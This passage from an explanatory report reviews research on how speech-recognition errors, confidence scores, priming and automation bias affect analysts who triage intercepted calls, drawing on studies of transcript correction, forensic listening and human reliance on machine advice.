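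The study would have filled several gaps in the published research. The volunteers needed current experience scanning foreign calls, and they would have made a decision much like the ones they made at work. The transcripts were in English, so they would have contained translation errors as well as recognition errors. The group planned to reuse the data from its first study, held in May, so it barred that study's participants. It may have wanted to compare two versions of the software on the same calls, but the notice gives no reason for reusing the data.

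No results from either study are known to be public. The notice also doesn't mention a comparison group that only listened, which the agency would have needed to measure what the transcripts added. It shows that the NSA took triage by machine transcript seriously enough to test it, but not that analysts already worked this way.

### Words that are missing from the text

Readers can notice a garbled sentence, but when a search finds nothing, they can't tell from the result whether nobody said the word or the recogniser got it wrong. Around 2008, Carmichael, Clough and colleagues, in *Multimedia Retrieval in MultiMatch*, tested ten staff of the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, a broadcast archive, all experienced at searching recordings. Each looked for two spoken terms in videos, one using a new system with a searchable machine transcript and the other using the archive's own catalogue,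 which had no transcripts. The recogniser had got "decoratie", Dutch for decoration, right and "Maria Callas" wrong.

| | With a transcript | Without a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| **"decoratie", average time** | 17.6 seconds | 43.5 seconds |
| **"decoratie", failed searches** | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **"Maria Callas", average time** | 77.2 seconds | 58.3 seconds |
| **"Maria Callas", failed searches** | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

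The correct transcript more than halved the search time, but the wrong one slowed the search, and most people who used it never found the name. Staff worked through the soundtrack by ear, as usual, when they had no transcript, but were less inclined to when they had one. Their remarks showed that they trusted the transcript because earlier searches had worked. Missing the name in this way is an omission error, and these people made it even though they knew the name was somewhere in the video. An analyst who searches a call for "Belgrade" doesn't know whether anyone said it, so has less reason to keep looking.

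With only five people in each group, a gap as large as four failures against one would arise by chance about one time in five. The paper's text also gives the failure rate as 90 per cent, which doesn't match its table. But a study of voicemail, which is closer to intercepted calls, offers some support. Vemuri and colleagues cite this earlier study, in which some people made more mistakes when summarising messages and finding information in them if they relied too heavily on the transcripts.

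Carmichael and colleagues proposed software that looks for phrases that sound like the search term. It found both places where the recogniser had garbled "Maria Callas". In a wider test on 2,083 transcribed words, it raised 75 false alarms and missed nine genuine cases. The researchers tried only a few search terms, all of them long, and short names would probably produce more false alarms.

### Correcting a machine draft

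An analyst who decides that a call matters may need an accurate transcript, and can either correct the machine's version or start afresh. Typing out a recording from scratch can take more than five times as long as the recording itself. In two studies with workers hired online, Gaur and colleagues (2016, *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*) found that correcting a machine transcript was faster than starting afresh only when its word error rate was below 30 per cent. They also warned that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth correcting. By this standard, a linguist would have lost time correcting transcripts from even the best recogniser in the British agencies' 2009 test, which had a 60 per cent error rate.

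A low error rate makes correction faster, but people still leave many errors uncorrected. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups of people corrected a transcript while the video kept playing. On average, they reduced the word error rate from 9.3 to 6.2 per cent, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. Some participants had trouble following the video after making a correction. Analysts can pause a call, so they should leave fewer errors.

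The errors that remain may include important ones. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington told a House of Lords committee about a University of York experiment in which people had to find and correct the errors in a machine transcript. One speaker had said "But yeah, no", and the recogniser had written "Yeah I know". Only 40 per cent of participants corrected it, so most left a denial transcribed as an admission. Harrington gives neither the number of participants nor an overall correction rate, and she may have chosen this example because it was striking.

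Careful correction can work much better than this. For *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), transcribers fluent in English and Spanish corrected Zoom's transcripts of online Spanish classes. Other people then transcribed a small part of the audio without seeing any machine output, and the two sets of transcripts agreed closely. But the transcribers who corrected Zoom's output had detailed rules and were responsible for every word, including repetitions and broken-off speech, while an analyst doing triage checks only enough to decide whether a call is worth more time. Transcripts that agree closely overall could also still contain an occasional error as serious as the one at York.

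### Why listening afterwards is not an independent check

An analyst who doubts a transcript can check it against the recording, but if the recording is bad, having read the words changes what people hear. Psychologists call this priming. When speech is indistinct, listeners fill the gaps with what they expect to hear, without noticing.

The linguist Helen Fraser has studied this with recordings from criminal cases. One is a 1994 emergency call in which a young man in New Zealand reported that his family had been murdered. Years later, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for the prosecution and the defence agreed that he was mistaken. The court kept the passage from the jury, which acquitted the caller.

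Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played part of this call to 50 students three times. Nobody heard the officer's phrase on the first playing, before the researchers had suggested anything. The researchers then told half the students that some people heard the phrase, and about half of that group now heard it, nearly all with some confidence. They first gave the other students a more plausible suggestion, "I can't breathe", which 84 per cent accepted. When they then suggested the officer's phrase, about half of this group heard that instead.

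Suggestions also made students hear words where they had heard none, with the share who heard no words falling from 38 to 14 per cent after the first suggestion. In the group that received the officer's phrase first, 36 per cent had heard "I can't breathe" without any prompting, but only 16 per cent still heard it after reading the wrong phrase. A bad transcript can therefore replace a better interpretation the listener had already reached.

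The effect is hard to undo. In an earlier experiment with 190 people, which Fraser and Kinoshita describe, listeners still heard the phrase after seeing evidence that it was wrong, and it affected their opinion of the caller's guilt. An invented phrase can also influence what listeners hear. In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, Fraser (2018) made up a phrase that vaguely fitted the sounds on a covert recording from a murder case, and a very high proportion of listeners heard it once she suggested it.

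*The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) found that listeners were much more likely to accept an inaccurate police transcript if they first heard the background to the case. Analysts normally know a good deal about the people they listen to. This helps them understand hints and nicknames, but it could also make them more likely to hear a threat that the software put in the transcript but nobody spoke.

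An invented example shows how much reading the transcript first can reduce the value of a check. Suppose a recogniser produces 100 surprising phrases from bad lines, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. A reviewer who listens without seeing the text confirms 95 per cent of the right phrases and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so about one in 170 of the confirmed phrases is wrong. A reviewer who reads the text first confirms the same share of right phrases but half the wrong ones, roughly as in the New Zealand experiment. About one in 18 of the confirmed phrases is then wrong, although the report may state in both cases that a linguist checked the audio.

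Priming is much less of a danger on clear recordings. When Vemuri and colleagues showed participants the wrong transcripts, taken from other parts of the talks, they answered 48 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 47 per cent when they had no transcript. Several looked away from the screen to avoid the distraction. But a transcript of a different passage is easy to reject, so the study doesn't test what happens when one plausible word is wrong in an otherwise accurate sentence. The York experiment did test this, although people there may have overlooked the error without mishearing anything.

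A correct transcript can also help listeners make out words they would otherwise miss. But an analyst can't tell from the experience of hearing a word whether the transcript has helped or misled them. An independent second opinion has to come from someone who listens before reading. Forensic experts do something like this, and Harrington reports that transcribing an indistinct recording can take them 60 to 100 times its length. At that rate, a four-minute call would take between four and nearly seven hours, which is feasible for a call that may lead to an arrest but not for every call in a queue.

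### Tone, hesitation and overlapping speech

Even an accurate transcript leaves out information that a listener would have. The words "Yes, he'll bring it" could be a promise, a joke or a reluctant answer after a long silence. The experiments on reading and listening provide little evidence about this loss, because they asked participants about facts such as a speaker's home town or how often he exercised, not whether he sounded frightened or sarcastic. Equal scores on factual questions don't show that readers and listeners would judge a threat equally well.

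Some of the loss comes from tidying the text. For the careful-reading experiment, Jones and colleagues removed 17 per cent of the words on average, mostly fillers, abandoned phrases and short responses such as "uh-huh". This suits a reader who wants facts, but it could also remove signs of doubt, as when a man says "he will, no, he might bring it". Official records can lose even more. *For the Record*, a 2023 article on English police interviews, notes that most of the written records involve a good deal of selective and subjective editing and summarising.

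Recognisers may also turn hesitation into something the speaker never said. In Harrington's example, a person said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now". The recogniser completed the broken-off word and produced a sentence about a cookie. The result is grammatical and sounds much like the original, so a reader has no reason to suspect it.

Imai, Chowdhury and Stent note in *Evaluating Open-Source ASR Systems* (2025) that recognisers still struggle when people talk at once. In Harrington's experience, the software sometimes leaves out the overlapping words and the remarks on either side, even when a person can hear them easily. Interruptions often come in arguments, or when one speaker tries to stop the other from saying too much. A transcript could make such a moment look like an orderly exchange with one reply missing.

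### What better recognisers change

Recent software makes far fewer errors on reasonably clear speech, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be hard to spot. For *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* (2026), Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran a current recogniser, CrisperWhisper, on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3 per cent. About 60 per cent of the errors were wrong words rather than missing or added ones, and 32.4 per cent of those wrong words changed the meaning but still made sense in context.

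Together, these figures mean that about 2 per cent of the words were wrong in a way that a reader could easily miss. In a phone conversation of 750 words, the typical length in the 2005 reading experiments, that would be about 15 words. Most would be trivial, but any of them could be a name, a number or a "not". The figure for intercepted calls is probably higher, because each of these recordings contained only one voice.

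Improvements of this size weaken some of the older findings. People who read a transcript with 10 per cent errors should have much less trouble than those who struggled with 50 per cent in 2003. Correcting such a transcript should also be faster than starting afresh, if the 30 per cent limit from 2016 still roughly holds. Some direct evidence also indicates that current transcripts help people who work between languages. In a pilot study with four trainee interpreters, Braun (2025) found that full machine transcripts, and ChatGPT summaries based on them, improved the quality of interpreting in simulated medical consultations. The study was too small to show how large the benefit is.

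Other findings may matter more now. The threefold gain in scanning speed came from error-free transcripts. Machine transcripts had too many errors to allow it in 2005, but it is becoming realistic for clear calls in well-supported languages. Analysts who can scan that fast have a strong reason not to play the audio. The Dutch archivists stopped checking the soundtrack because the transcripts had usually been right, and the users in 2000 turned to the audio when they saw nonsense. Better software will produce transcripts that are right more often and contain less nonsense. Linguists using current software may therefore check the audio less, but no published experiment has tested this, and the inference rests on small and mostly old studies.

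Older results still apply to calls on bad lines, where transcripts can contain many obvious errors. An analyst's queue probably mixes these calls with clear ones, and habits formed on good transcripts may carry over to bad ones.

Harrington's evidence to the Lords includes a phone recording from a noisy pub that commercial recognisers transcribed badly. One wrote "Nicki Minaj" for "onion bhaji", and another wrote "drug coverage" for "dragon curry". An analyst would probably notice the first error and play the recording. The second could produce a keyword hit in a narcotics case, and an analyst who read "drug coverage" before listening might then hear those words in the recording.

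## What confidence scores do to an analyst's judgement

Analysts can't replay every call to check for transcription errors, such as "dragon curry" transcribed as "drug coverage". Confidence scores could show them which words to check, but analysts may also skip the recording when they see a high score. The main public example from intelligence work is a display that researchers designed with analysts but did not test on them. The experiments instead involved dictation, transcript correction, logic puzzles and simulated missions for uncrewed vehicles.

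### A display designed with analysts

Ha and colleagues developed their display, Confides, with the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences. They first interviewed a language specialist from the US Department of Defense for an hour about current tools, tasks and difficulties, then met regularly with the department's analysts throughout 2023 for feedback. They wanted to help analysts judge a transcript's quality and decide when to trust it and when to take the time to listen. They also wanted to let analysts correct the text and find patterns in a conversation.

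Confides gets its transcripts and scores from Amazon's speech-to-text service. An analyst who points at an underlined word sees its exact score. A row of bars represents the recording, with one bar for each segment. Longer segments have wider bars, and segments with lower average scores have fainter ones. Clicking on a bar plays the segment, so an analyst can check a doubtful passage in seconds. But the segments that most need checking are the faintest on the screen, and an analyst in a hurry may look at the boldest ones first.

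Amazon keeps its calculation secret, so Ha and colleagues warn analysts to treat the scores as a rough guide to possible flaws. In an independent test, *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers, including Amazon's. For each transcript, they found the score threshold that best separated wrong words from right ones. Even at these thresholds, only 52 per cent of the flagged words in Amazon's transcripts were wrong, and the flags caught only 56 per cent of the wrong words. Analysts would probably do worse, because they can't choose the best threshold without knowing the correct text.

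Amazon's scores also seem too high on average. In the same test they averaged 0.98, although the word error rate was 8 per cent. Dropped words, which have no score, account for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

Ha and colleagues left a user study of Confides for later, noting that earlier research on highlighting transcription errors had been inconclusive. Their example from the Nixon White House tapes follows an imaginary analyst, so it shows how the designers expected people to use the scores but isn't evidence of what real analysts do.

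### Looking for pandas on the Nixon tapes

The White House recorded Nixon's conversations with hidden microphones, so the sound is often poor. The analyst has an hour and a half of audio and wants to find out when the two Chinese pandas were expected to arrive. A search for "pandas" finds only two mentions, which seems too few. The first, which scored 52 per cent, is in a line that also contains the words "pan" and "panther". The analyst plays the audio, hears that the recogniser has transcribed "pandas" as these other words, and corrects the transcript. Confides has no search-and-replace function, because its designers wanted analysts to listen before changing a word.

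The low score was useful here because it gave the analyst another reason to listen, but it was attached to a mention that the search had already found. If the recogniser had written "pan" every time, the search for "pandas" would have found nothing, and the analyst would have had no low score to investigate.

Two lines later, the two perfect scores for "April 1st" appear next to a mention of "pans". The analyst decides not to play the audio and accepts that the pandas were arriving on that date. But the recogniser was still getting the animals wrong in that line, and it may have dropped a word such as "after" or "not". Playing the line would have shown whether the speaker was giving the pandas' arrival date.

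Even a perfect transcript would only show what the people in the room expected. The pandas reached Washington on 16 April 1972. The analyst's question was about the plan, so "April 1st" may be a correct answer, but a report that the pandas arrived on that date would be wrong by 15 days. To avoid that mistake, the analyst would need to check another source, such as the zoo's records.

The analyst also wants to know which places the speakers considered for the pandas. The transcript lists San Diego, St. Louis, New York and Chicago, with scores between 93 and 100 per cent. This time the analyst listens and hears that the pandas will go to the National Zoo in Washington. One speaker explains that animals given to the United States traditionally go there.

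The recogniser transcribed the four city names correctly, and the speakers had considered those cities, but a reader could easily have concluded that the pandas were going to one of them. Although the confidence scores were high, the analyst checked the audio because the transcript's grammar was poor. A more fluent transcript with the same scores would have given the analyst less reason to listen.

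### Marking doubtful words

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) reports a test of the kind of underlining that later inspired Confides. Sixteen people at the University of Cambridge each dictated 40 short paragraphs and looked for errors in the recogniser's text, which had a word error rate of 8.5 per cent. For half the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, using a stronger colour for lower confidence scores. The line was barely visible under words scored above 0.9. The table shows the share of errors people found.

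| | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors scored 0.9 or lower** | 81% | 92% |
| **Errors scored above 0.9** | 82% | 71% |
| **All errors** | 81% | 84% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The fall in the second row could be chance, but if it was real, it would explain why underlining did so little overall. Vertanen and Kristensson thought participants had probably trusted the display and stopped checking the words it left unmarked. The participants had also just spoken the sentences themselves, so they could compare the text with what they remembered saying, which an analyst reading a stranger's call can't do.

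If both changes were real and held elsewhere, underlining would lead people to find an extra 11 per cent of the marked errors but miss an extra 11 per cent of the unmarked ones. It would help overall only if the software marked more than half of the errors. With Amazon's figure of 56 per cent, people would find only about one more error in every hundred.

Kuhn and colleagues found no clear benefit from highlighting words in transcripts when they tested it on 36 native German speakers. Participants corrected Whisper transcripts, which had word error rates of about 6 per cent, while the audio played only once. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47 per cent when the software highlighted nothing, 48 per cent when it highlighted about 4 per cent of the words, and 45 per cent when it highlighted between 13 and 21 per cent.

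People noticed the moderate highlighting and were significantly more likely to change a marked word than an unmarked one. With heavier highlighting, the difference was not significant. Of the sixteen people who commented on the feature, ten found it irritating and seven said they had ignored it after a while.

A warning can be audible instead of visual. In Nowrin and Vertanen's main experiment, 48 people dictated phrases and heard a synthetic voice read back the transcript from Google's recogniser. They could listen only once before saying whether the transcript contained an error.

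| How the software played the text | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Normal speed** | 80% |
| **Everything slowed down** | 76% |
| **Only doubtful phrases slowed down** | 85% |
| **A beep before doubtful phrases** | 79% |

Slowing only the doubtful phrases was significantly better than slowing everything, but not significantly better than normal speed. It added about a third of a second to the average time per phrase. The beep, which used the same scores and threshold, did no better than normal playback. This is weak evidence that a warning works better when it also makes the doubtful words easier to examine. Confides can do something similar, but only if the analyst chooses to click on a doubtful segment.

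### Labels on a machine's advice

When software reports a keyword hit, an analyst must accept, reject or check it. Two experiments tested how confidence labels affect decisions about a machine's advice, though neither used speech.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time. They called a label calibrated if it gave right advice high confidence or wrong advice low confidence, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels.

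People whose first answer was right were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when that advice was labelled high confidence. Low confidence labels on right advice had a larger effect. People whose first answer was wrong usually accepted right advice when its label was high, but usually finished with a wrong answer when its label was low. Analysts who behaved like this when sorting calls would dismiss genuine hits from bad lines because the software was unsure of them. A dismissed hit can become an omission error even though the software found the right call.

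The 20-point gain doesn't show what an agency would achieve by calibrating its scores in the usual sense. Fregosi and colleagues judged calibration separately for each piece of advice, so if nine out of ten words scored 0.9 were right, they would have counted the tenth as miscalibrated. In effect, they compared labels that pointed towards the right answer with labels that pointed away from it, and a well-calibrated system produces some of both. Every piece of advice also had a label, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without any. The puzzles came in a fixed order and differed between the conditions, which may have affected the results.

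*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles in each. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw a label showing whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the rest saw no label. The researchers correctly told the students who saw labels that "highly" confident advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat" confident advice 60 per cent.

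| | No label | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted** | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| **Time for a correct decision** | 11.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Students with labels did no better overall than students without them. The labels led them to accept highly confident advice faster and more often, which made them worse at catching its errors. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ between the two confidence levels.

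This is partly because, with only two choices, following advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still better than rejecting it. The lower label was therefore only a reason to check the vehicle data more carefully. The students took longer over these missions, but the extra time didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their scores differed in how well they picked out errors. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels that matched the right answer, and accuracy rose sharply. The recognisers Kuhn and colleagues tested failed to flag 36 to 64 per cent of the wrong words, even at their best thresholds, and highlighting made no clear difference. In a single experiment, Vertanen and Kristensson found a clear gain on the errors their scores had flagged and a possible loss on the rest.

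The students' results show that calibration alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. The benefit also depends on what a person can do about a low score. Tatasciore and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could improve their decisions by rejecting it. Some reported doing so, although it meant ignoring the advice when it was right.

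Rejecting every low-scoring hit would be a poor rule for intercepted calls. A hit with a score of 0.25 is probably false, but if one in four such hits is genuine, an analyst who plays the short passages around 20 of them should find about five. Rejecting all 20 would save a few minutes but miss those five. Whether a hit is worth playing depends on its score, the time listening takes and the value of the call.

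Time pressure may explain some of the differences, but none of these studies tested it directly. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded warnings helped in some earlier experiments where people had a second task, and suggest that people with less time to check advice may depend more on the warnings. Their own students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. However, the German speakers had to correct text as fast as people spoke it, and highlighting still didn't help them. Time pressure may make people use scores more, but that won't help if the scores are inaccurate.

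Vertanen and Kristensson suspected that marking doubtful words becomes less useful as the error rate rises, because the software marks so much of the text that people ignore the marks and check everything. Kuhn and colleagues' results with heavy highlighting fit this explanation. On a bad phone line, where half the words may be wrong, an analyst could learn little from the marks except that the whole transcript is poor.

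None of these experiments used trained linguists or intercepted calls. Their evidence that confidence scores would change what analysts check is stronger than their evidence that the scores would improve analysts' decisions.

### Words left out and calls never shown

A recogniser normally scores only the words it writes, so a word it drops has no score to alert the analyst. The "not" missing from the Belgrade transcript is an error of this kind. Kuhn and colleagues counted 7,489 dropped words across their 810 transcripts, or about nine for every three minutes of speech, and had to exclude all of them from their test of the scores.

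A dropped word can even make a segment look more reliable. Suppose a segment has five words scored 0.95 and one scored 0.35, so the average is 0.85. If the recogniser drops the doubtful word, the average rises to 0.95. In Confides, the segment's bar would become bolder even though the transcript had lost information.

Software can warn about some missing words if it keeps the alternatives it rejected. Vertanen and Kristensson used a recogniser that listed competing words for each position, including no word at all. If silence has a probability of 0.6 and "not" has 0.4, the transcript omits "not", but their display leaves an underlined gap. The lower the probability of silence, the wider the gap. An analyst who saw a gap between "will" and "bring" would have a reason to play the call.

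Vertanen and Kristensson did not report how many missing words people found with these gaps. The method also works only if the recogniser generated a candidate word at that point. If an earlier step removed a faint voice as noise, there are no rejected words to display.

People can often notice missing words if they know what the text should say. In the experiment with the synthetic voice, participants had the original phrase in front of them and located 62 per cent of the missing words but only 2 per cent of the added ones. An analyst has no original text and has to notice an omission from the meaning of the sentence, which may still read normally without the missing word.

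A summary can lose further information, because a language model may leave out a sentence that the recogniser transcribed correctly. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025), which reports an exploratory design project, argues that people need visual conventions for showing uncertainty in such summaries. Word scores from the original transcript are not enough, because a sentence missing from the summary has no words to underline.

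For triage, the most serious limit concerns calls that analysts never see. If the threshold is 0.6 and a call's only hit scores 0.55, the software shows the analyst neither the hit nor its score. If the recogniser missed the keyword completely, there is no score to show. None of the experiments tested this situation, because participants saw every transcript, puzzle or mission they had to judge. On the invented day with the looser threshold, a better display could improve decisions about the 430 or so flagged calls, but it couldn't alert anyone to the 17 or 18 relevant calls that weren't flagged.

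An agency could still use confidence scores when checking unseen calls for misses, by sampling more heavily from calls with low average scores. In Kuhn and colleagues' test, a transcript's average score predicted its error rate better than a word's score predicted whether that word was wrong.

Each recogniser would need its own threshold for a low average confidence score. In one test, Google's and Whisper's scores both averaged 0.94, but Google's word error rate was 24 per cent and Whisper's was 8 per cent. There would also need to be a check that doesn't depend on scores, such as comparing the length of a conversation with the amount of text. If two men talk for four minutes and the transcript contains 30 words, someone should listen to the call, however high the confidence scores are for those words.

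## When people follow or ignore machine advice

Even with well-calibrated scores and a clear display, analysts may follow the software when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. In experiments, people have done both, sometimes in the same task. The participants were members of the public, military cadets, radiologists and emergency dispatchers, not linguists sorting intercepted calls.

### Omission and commission errors in triage

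The usual omission error in triage is missing a relevant call because the software didn't flag it or ranked it low. An analyst can also miss a relevant remark within a call by playing only the passages the software marked.

Commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong output, vary in how much harm they do. If a false keyword hit leads an analyst to play a call about lunch, the analyst loses four minutes and discovers the mistake by listening. The harm is far greater if an analyst reports from a wrong transcript without playing the audio.

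Agencies are more likely to discover commission errors than omissions. A colleague who knows the case may notice that a wrong report contradicts other information, but an unheard call produces no report to question. A manager who judged the software by complaints about reports would learn about some of its commission errors and almost none of its omissions.

### When leaving a call unheard is sensible

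Analysts who skip low-ranked calls may be using their time well. On the invented day with 10,000 calls, about 18 per cent of the 122 calls with the strongest hits are relevant, compared with 0.18 per cent of the roughly 9,570 unflagged calls. Four minutes spent on a call from the top group is therefore about 100 times as likely to turn up something relevant as four minutes spent on an unflagged call. A team with ten hours should start with the top group, even though it will miss 17 or 18 relevant calls among the unflagged ones. The main exception is that analysts should still check a random sample of unflagged calls to estimate how many relevant ones they are missing.

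Following the ranking despite a good reason to doubt it is better evidence of automation bias than a count of unheard relevant calls, which can't prove it. Suppose a colleague warns an analyst that one target has switched to a dialect the speech recogniser handles badly. If the analyst has time to play that target's low-ranked calls but doesn't, the analyst is probably giving the ranking too much weight.

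An agency could also run an experiment in which it places the same calls near the top of some analysts' queues and near the bottom of others', then asks all the analysts to listen to the calls and judge their relevance. Some difference between the groups' judgments would be reasonable, because a high rank is evidence that a call matters, but a difference larger than the ranking's accuracy justified would be bias. The agency could then make the ranking less accurate, tell the analysts, and see whether they relied on it less.

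### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after they answered, and they could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

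People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know nothing about AI distrust it, while those who know a little overestimate it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

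However, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The results are therefore better evidence of who accepts advice than of who gives it too much weight.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

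| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice rounds answered correctly** | 77% | 52% |
| **Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds with wrong AI advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row gives estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice score and background in AI. On either measure, the cadets made less than half as many commission errors as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also volunteers, and 45 per cent of those invited took part.

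Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure is probably misleading. If half the advice was correct, people kept their original answer in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of them had probably already answered correctly, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only disagreements, but their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

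Like the cadets, linguists have relevant training and a professional stake in getting the answer right. But a cadet could check the advice by looking at the picture again, while a linguist may need several minutes to check a transcript. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors, which matter most in a queue, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Kahn and colleagues add that people may over-rely on a machine because their organisation's procedures tell them to, rather than because of their own bias. An analyst who never sees the calls below a threshold, for instance, can't be biased about them, so if the threshold is too high, whoever set it made the mistake.

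### Experts and their own kind of work

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. Analysts may likewise leave errors in a machine transcript uncorrected, because checking it takes the extra effort of playing the recording.

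Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies, which found no bias, all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies where experts did show it while doing their own kind of work.

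Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that experiments on the public overstate how often linguists would accept a wrong transcript. The survey's explanation is that online workers rush to complete as many tasks as possible. A linguist with hundreds of calls waiting also has reason to hurry, so expertise may do less to prevent this mistake in a long queue than in an unhurried experiment.

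Few experiments have studied intelligence analysis. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without a proprietary AI tool. One of the researchers worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha. With so few participants, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. The comparison also can't show by itself what people do when the tool is wrong.

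Cybersecurity teams, like linguists sorting intercepted calls, work through a steady stream of items, most of which need only a quick look. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people familiar with technical systems sort simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some participants came to accept its recommendations almost automatically, while others kept checking and overriding it after an early mistake, even when its later advice was right. Participants were also more likely to accept advice that was worded assertively.

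If linguists reacted the same way, one bad week with a new recogniser could put them off it for months, and one good week could make them careless. But the evidence is weak, because Malamas and Koutras describe these patterns without saying how large they were. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so early mistakes alone can't explain why some people came to trust the tool and others did not.

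### Giving a machine too little weight

In other experiments, people did worse because they gave good predictions too little weight. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. Each statement appeared with a calibrated probability, based on the language model GPT-4o, that it was true.

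With the AI's help, people classified 73.5 per cent of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have got by copying it. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added useful information. But when it gave a probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy it.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50 per cent chance of being true. They still gave their own opinions too much weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mostly to overconfidence rather than distrust of the AI. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time.

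A second stage, with new participants, compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decided | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| **People without AI predictions** | 68.9% |
| **People with AI predictions** | 72.3% |
| **AI alone** | 73.3% |
| **AI when confident, otherwise people without predictions** | 74.7% |
| **AI when confident, otherwise people with predictions** | 74.9% |

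Results were best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions for their cases made almost no further difference. Leaving very low-ranked calls unheard is a similar arrangement, so the experiment supports it in principle.

The experiment doesn't support any particular threshold for calls, however. It counted both kinds of wrong answer equally, and about two-thirds of the statements were true. On the invented day, software that rejected every call would be right 99.5 per cent of the time but find none of the relevant ones. Agarwal and colleagues could also calibrate the AI's probabilities on thousands of statements with known answers, whereas an agency doesn't know which of its unheard calls were relevant.

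Better software could reduce the benefit of dividing the work between people and AI. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labour would be barely more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. Linguists would probably stay useful for longer on calls in dialects that software handles badly.

### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

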